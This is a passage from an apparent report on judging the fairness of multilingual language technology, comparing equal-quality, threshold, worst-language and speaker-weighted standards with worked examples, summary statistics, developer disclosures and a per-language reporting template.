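Poor output can also harm people who never use the system. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026), a commentary that relies on reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes websites in small languages that are full of machine-translation mistakes. Well-meaning people publish some of these pages to increase the amount of text in a language, but they cannot judge whether the translation is right. AI developers then collect the pages as training data, and the next model is trained on the mistakes.

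Wikipedia is a likely place for this to happen, because an edition in a small language may have only a handful of editors to remove bad articles. These articles would also distort evaluation. Joshi and colleagues classified languages partly by their number of Wikipedia pages, so many machine-written articles could make a language look better resourced while making its training data worse.

Global Voices gives no figures for how much of any language's web is machine-translated, or for how much worse a model becomes after training on it. Native speakers could estimate the first by checking a random sample of pages, and researchers could measure the second by training the same model with and without the pages that fail. Until then, the downward spiral remains a prediction, and the reports of faulty pages don't show how common they are.

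### Four standards of fairness

Suppose a city must choose between two systems for a letter-writing service in four languages. In this example, a given score means the same quality in every language, which is seldom true of real metrics.

| Language | Share of speakers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 90 | 76 |
| Second | 30% | 90 | 76 |
| Third | 30% | 90 | 76 |
| Fourth | 10% | 30 | 72 |
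| Average of the four languages | | 75 | 75 |

The averages are equal, yet hardly anyone would call the systems equally fair. Which one the city should prefer depends on its standard:

| Standard | Figure to compare | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | highest score minus lowest | 60 | 4 |
| Minimum adequate level, here 70 | languages that reach it | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Priority to the worst-served language | lowest score | 30 | 72 |
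| Weighting by speakers | average per speaker | 84 | 75.6 |

Equal quality is the most demanding standard. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) defines linguistic fairness as zero variance between languages in a model's loss, a measure of its errors. This standard suits a government that owes all its citizens the same service. However, a system that performs equally badly in every language also meets it, as does one whose developer has lowered the quality of its French to match its Yoruba.

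A minimum level avoids this problem and matches how people use text, since they have to decide whether a letter is good enough to send. Song and colleagues call for measurable thresholds before anyone describes a language as supported. Choosing a threshold is difficult because the choice can change the result. At 70, system B passes in all four languages. At 80 it passes in none, while A still passes in three. The evaluator should therefore base the threshold on the task and set it before seeing the scores. On the Contrastive ESA scale, for example, 65 means a text needs only light proofreading. That may be enough for a letter to a landlord, but not for instructions on taking a medicine.

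### Counting speakers or counting languages

An evaluator who wants the greatest total benefit has to decide how much each language counts. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, offer a formula that makes this choice explicit. The usefulness of a technology in language l is its score there divided by the best possible score:

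u_l = score in l ÷ best possible score

The demand for the technology in that language depends on its number of speakers, n_l, and on an exponent, τ (tau), between 0 and 1:

d_l = n_l^τ ÷ (sum of n^τ over all languages)

The overall measure adds up usefulness weighted by demand:

M = sum of d_l × u_l over all languages

M is 0 if the technology helps nobody and 1 if it is perfect in every language. When τ = 1, each language counts in proportion to its speakers. When τ = 0, every language counts the same, because any number to the power of 0 is 1. For the two systems, multiplied by 100, the formula gives:

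| τ | Weight of the fourth language | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 80.3 | 75.4 |
| 1 | 10% | 84.0 | 75.6 |

System B never has a higher overall score than System A. Even when all languages count equally, the two tie, because A scores 14 points more than B in each of three languages and 42 points less in the fourth.

With τ = 1, a developer also has little reason to improve A in the fourth language. Raising its score there from 30 to 90 would add 6 points to the overall measure, while raising the other three from 90 to 97 would add 6.3. This is because the formula counts each person equally, and the fourth language has a third as many speakers as each of the others. But the formula also treats a point as equally valuable to everyone, even though someone who already gets good letters gains little from seven more points, while someone whose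 letters score 30 cannot use them at all. Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between scores and real usefulness may not be linear.

The exponent also changes which languages deserve investment. Blasi and colleagues found that weighting languages by their number of speakers favoured Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which current technology already served fairly well. An intermediate exponent favoured populous but badly served languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. Weighting all languages equally favoured those of small communities, such as Northern Sámi and Warlpiri. They also found that the economic output of a language's users predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of users did, so if nobody chooses the weights deliberately, economic output may well determine them.

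When a task has no natural maximum, Blasi and colleagues divide by the score of the best language, so any difference in the metric's scale between languages affects M. They also seem to count languages without a published result as zero. Their question-answering data covered at most 17 languages, so M is very low for that task when all the world's languages count equally. Counting missing results as zero is a reasonable way to measure what researchers have demonstrated, but it can understate the quality users get.

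### The case for the worst-served language

The usual argument for looking at the lowest score comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, apply it to choosing a model. Their reasoning starts from principles that look hard to reject:

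1. If one system is at least as good as another in every language, prefer it. This doesn't settle the choice between A and B, because each is better somewhere.
2. If two systems differ in only two languages, prefer the one with the smaller gap, provided that it raises the lower score and stays within the range of the other system's two scores.
3. The choice should not depend on which language is which, or on stretching the scale in the same way for all languages.

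They use a theorem from economics to show that anyone who accepts these principles must choose the system with the highest minimum score. They also assume that the evaluator could mix systems, for example by sending each request to A or B at random.

The second principle is the questionable one because it ignores the size of gains and losses. Under this principle, a system that scores 32 in one language and 31 in another is better than one that scores 90 and 30, because its lower score is one point higher and the gap between its scores is smaller. Few people who run a public service would accept a 58-point loss for speakers of the first language in exchange for a one-point gain for speakers of the second.

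Choudhury and Deshpande's second argument, which doesn't depend on this principle, applies when the evaluator doesn't know who will use the system or when the users may change. If every user spoke the fourth language, A would average 30 and B 72. B never averages less than 72, whatever the mix of users. Choosing the system with the highest minimum score therefore protects against an unfavorable mix. That protection is valuable to a developer entering a new market, but less so to a city with a recent census.

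Judging models by their worst language instead of their average would have changed some real choices. Choudhury and Deshpande compare models on the XTREME benchmark, where XLM-R and Google's MMTE had almost the same average accuracy at labelling parts of speech, 72.6% and 72.3%. In the worst language, XLM-R got 15.9% and MMTE got 43.1%. Anyone who read only the average would have picked XLM-R, but MMTE had the higher minimum on three of the nine tasks.

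When systems have equal or nearly equal averages, Choudhury and Deshpande suggest using the lowest score to break the tie. By that rule, a city that counts its four languages equally should choose system B. If the lowest scores are also equal, the evaluator compares the second lowest, and so on. Researchers should first check whether an unusually low score comes from an unreliable test set, and they should also say which principle they follow.

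The case for setting a minimum score for every language, and reporting the lowest score beside it, is strongest for services that people cannot easily avoid, such as a tax office. A minimum protects speakers of the fourth language without requiring large losses in other languages to gain one point. Weighting scores by number of speakers is better suited to deciding where a limited budget would help the most people, as long as somebody also checks which languages the weighting neglects.

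### Figures that summarise a gap

Researchers often describe unfairness with a single number. One is the coefficient of variation from the *XQ-MEval* tests, which measures the spread of the scores relative to their average. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, is

G = average difference between two languages ÷ (2 × average score)

where the average covers all pairs of languages, including each language paired with itself. A value of 0 means that all scores are the same. The table adds system C, which scores 20 in every language.

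| System | Average | Lowest score | Coefficient of variation | Gini | Average × (1 − Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 30 | 35% | 0.15 | 63.8 |
| B | 75 | 72 | 2% | 0.01 | 74.3 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 0% | 0 | 20.0 |

System C is useless, yet it is the fairest by either the coefficient of variation or the Gini coefficient. Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *DEPART* and add that these measures can be small even when the gaps between languages are large. Among the seven models they tested, even the one with the lowest Gini coefficient had an average gap between its best and worst languages of about a third of its average score. The last column shows a measure from the economist Amartya Sen, which corrects for this by accounting for both how high the scores are and how equal they are. But readers can't tell from 63.8 alone that one language scored 30.

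Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, use a different standard, equal opportunity. They estimate what a typical current model scores in each language and task, then divide a model's score by that estimate. They count a model as fair if its ratios are similar in all languages. This makes sense for comparing developers, who did not cause the shortage of Yoruba text, but it can be badly misleading for users. If typical models score 10 in Maasai and 90 in French, a model with those scores has a ratio of 1 in both languages and looks fair.

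Their method does correct for differences in test difficulty. Haitian Creole appeared in only one of the 11 test sets they used, an easy one, so a simple average of published scores put it among the ten best-served languages. After they adjusted for test difficulty, it ranked 34th. They also found that GPT-4 did better overall than two older, smaller models, mBERT and mT5-Base, but its results varied more between languages.

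*Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) uses ranks to avoid comparing COMET scores across languages. In its test of translation between 21 European languages, each source language gets points for each target language, from 0 for the worst to 19 for the best. English ranked highest and Lithuanian lowest. Ranks don't require a common scale, but they can't show whether translations from Lithuanian are slightly worse than the others or unusable.

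The lowest score has weaknesses too:

- It tends to fall as an evaluator adds languages, so a developer can raise it by leaving the hardest ones out.
- It exaggerates bad luck. If a system's true score is 70 in each of 20 languages and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest measured score will be about 64 on average.
- It depends on the metric, as the conflicting Sinhala scores in *XQ-MEval* showed.

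An evaluator should retest the lowest-scoring language on new texts and with human raters before reporting it as the worst served.

### What developers disclose

A list of supported languages gives little information about quality. In *Gemma 4 31B*, the model card for an open model, Google DeepMind claims support for more than 140 languages. Developers often back up such claims with an average on MMMLU, a multiple-choice test that covered 14 languages when Uppadhyay and colleagues used it. Suppose a developer claims 140 languages and reports an average of 85 out of 100 in 14 of them. The average over all 140 could be anywhere from 8.5 to 98.5, depending on the scores in the 126 untested languages.

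In tests of moral reasoning, *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found a persistent gap between the language support developers advertise and how well their models perform. Differences between English and languages such as Arabic and Hindi recurred even in model families marketed as multilingual.

Some developers have published results by language. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o listed question-answering scores in English and five African languages, with roughly 500 questions in each. GPT-4o mini scored 93.9 in English, 58.5 in Hausa and 37.4 in Northern Sotho. This is a good way to report results because a Hausa speaker can find the Hausa score and work out its margin of error, about four points. But these questions test how well a model understands Hausa and don't measure how well it writes the language.

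The summaries of current system cards focus on other risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) starts with hacking ability, resistance to misuse and alignment, and Anthropic's summary for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also features hacking and alignment prominently. OpenAI's first evaluations, which test harmful requests and prompts designed to get around safety training, report results by type of harm or attack, not by language. Readers cannot tell from those figures whether the safeguards work in Hausa, and Song and colleagues report that safeguards tend to work less well in low-resource languages.

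Anyone who needs a model for a particular language should search the full model card, including its appendices, and note the date, because developers sometimes revise cards after publishing them. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists separate cards for different Gemini models and gives the date of each update. Google DeepMind last updated the Gemini 4 Argon card on 13 October 2026. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on a health test 19 days after publishing the card, because it had set up the test wrongly.

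If the card does contain a result for the language, four questions show how much it is worth:

- Is it a score for that language, or an average that includes it?
- Did the model write in the language, or only read it and pick an answer?
- Did people write or check the test in that language?
- Who or what graded the answers?

Independent researchers have trouble filling the gap for writing. Uppadhyay and colleagues ran seven open models on 15 mostly multiple-choice tests in 63 languages. Average scores on knowledge tests rose from 43% in class 1 of Joshi and colleagues' scheme to 68% in class 5, and on reasoning tests from 38% to 71%. These averages mix tests of different difficulty, but the trend held after the researchers allowed for that. They left text generation out of the main analysis because their results for it covered only 12 languages, all from India, too few for their statistical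 method. Hu and colleagues could not fit a more detailed model because many benchmark results are published only as an average over languages. They ask future evaluators to publish results for each language separately.

### A reporting template

A fair report has one row for every language the developer claims to support, including any that nobody tested. This invented example is for a system that writes letters in five languages. Two native speakers judged whether each letter was usable after light proofreading, and the developer had promised beforehand that at least 80% would be usable.

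| Language and variety | Usable letters | 95% interval | Wrong-language output | Metric checked against raters in this language | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French (France) | 188 of 200 (94%) | 90–97% | 0% | yes, 200 letters | meets the standard |
| Hausa (Nigeria, Latin script) | 142 of 200 (71%) | 64–77% | 2% | yes, 200 letters | below the standard |
| Asante Twi | 31 of 40 (78%) | 62–88% | 5% | no, too few letters | unclear |
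| Zulu | no human ratings | none | 1% | no | not measured |
| Maasai | no human ratings | none | not checked | no | not measured |

The average over the three measured languages is 81%, just above the promised 80%. The developer could cite that figure in a press release to claim that the system meets its standard, despite having shown this for only one language in five.

The Hausa interval lies entirely below 80%, so the developer has to improve the system. For Twi, 40 letters are too few to tell whether the system reaches 80%, so the next step is to rate more. The Zulu output may be excellent, but without a check in Zulu, even a high metric score is not a measurement of its quality. If its cell is left empty, readers may think the language has no problems. Writing "not measured" prevents that, and leaving such languages out of every average avoids counting them as either good or useless.

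The table needs a few lines of text with it:

- The lowest measured result and its language, here Hausa at 71%, and the number of supported languages without a result, here two.
- The weights behind any average. If the average counts speakers, give the average that counts languages equally as well.
- The version of the system, the date, and where the test texts came from. A new version needs new ratings.
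- Who the raters were, how well they agreed, and whether the groups scored any shared texts. Without shared texts, the report should not present the 23 points between French and Hausa as an exact gap.
- The price of the same request in each language relative to English.
- A few typical faults in each language, described by a native speaker. "Leaves out deadlines" tells a public office more about the risk than a score of 71% does.
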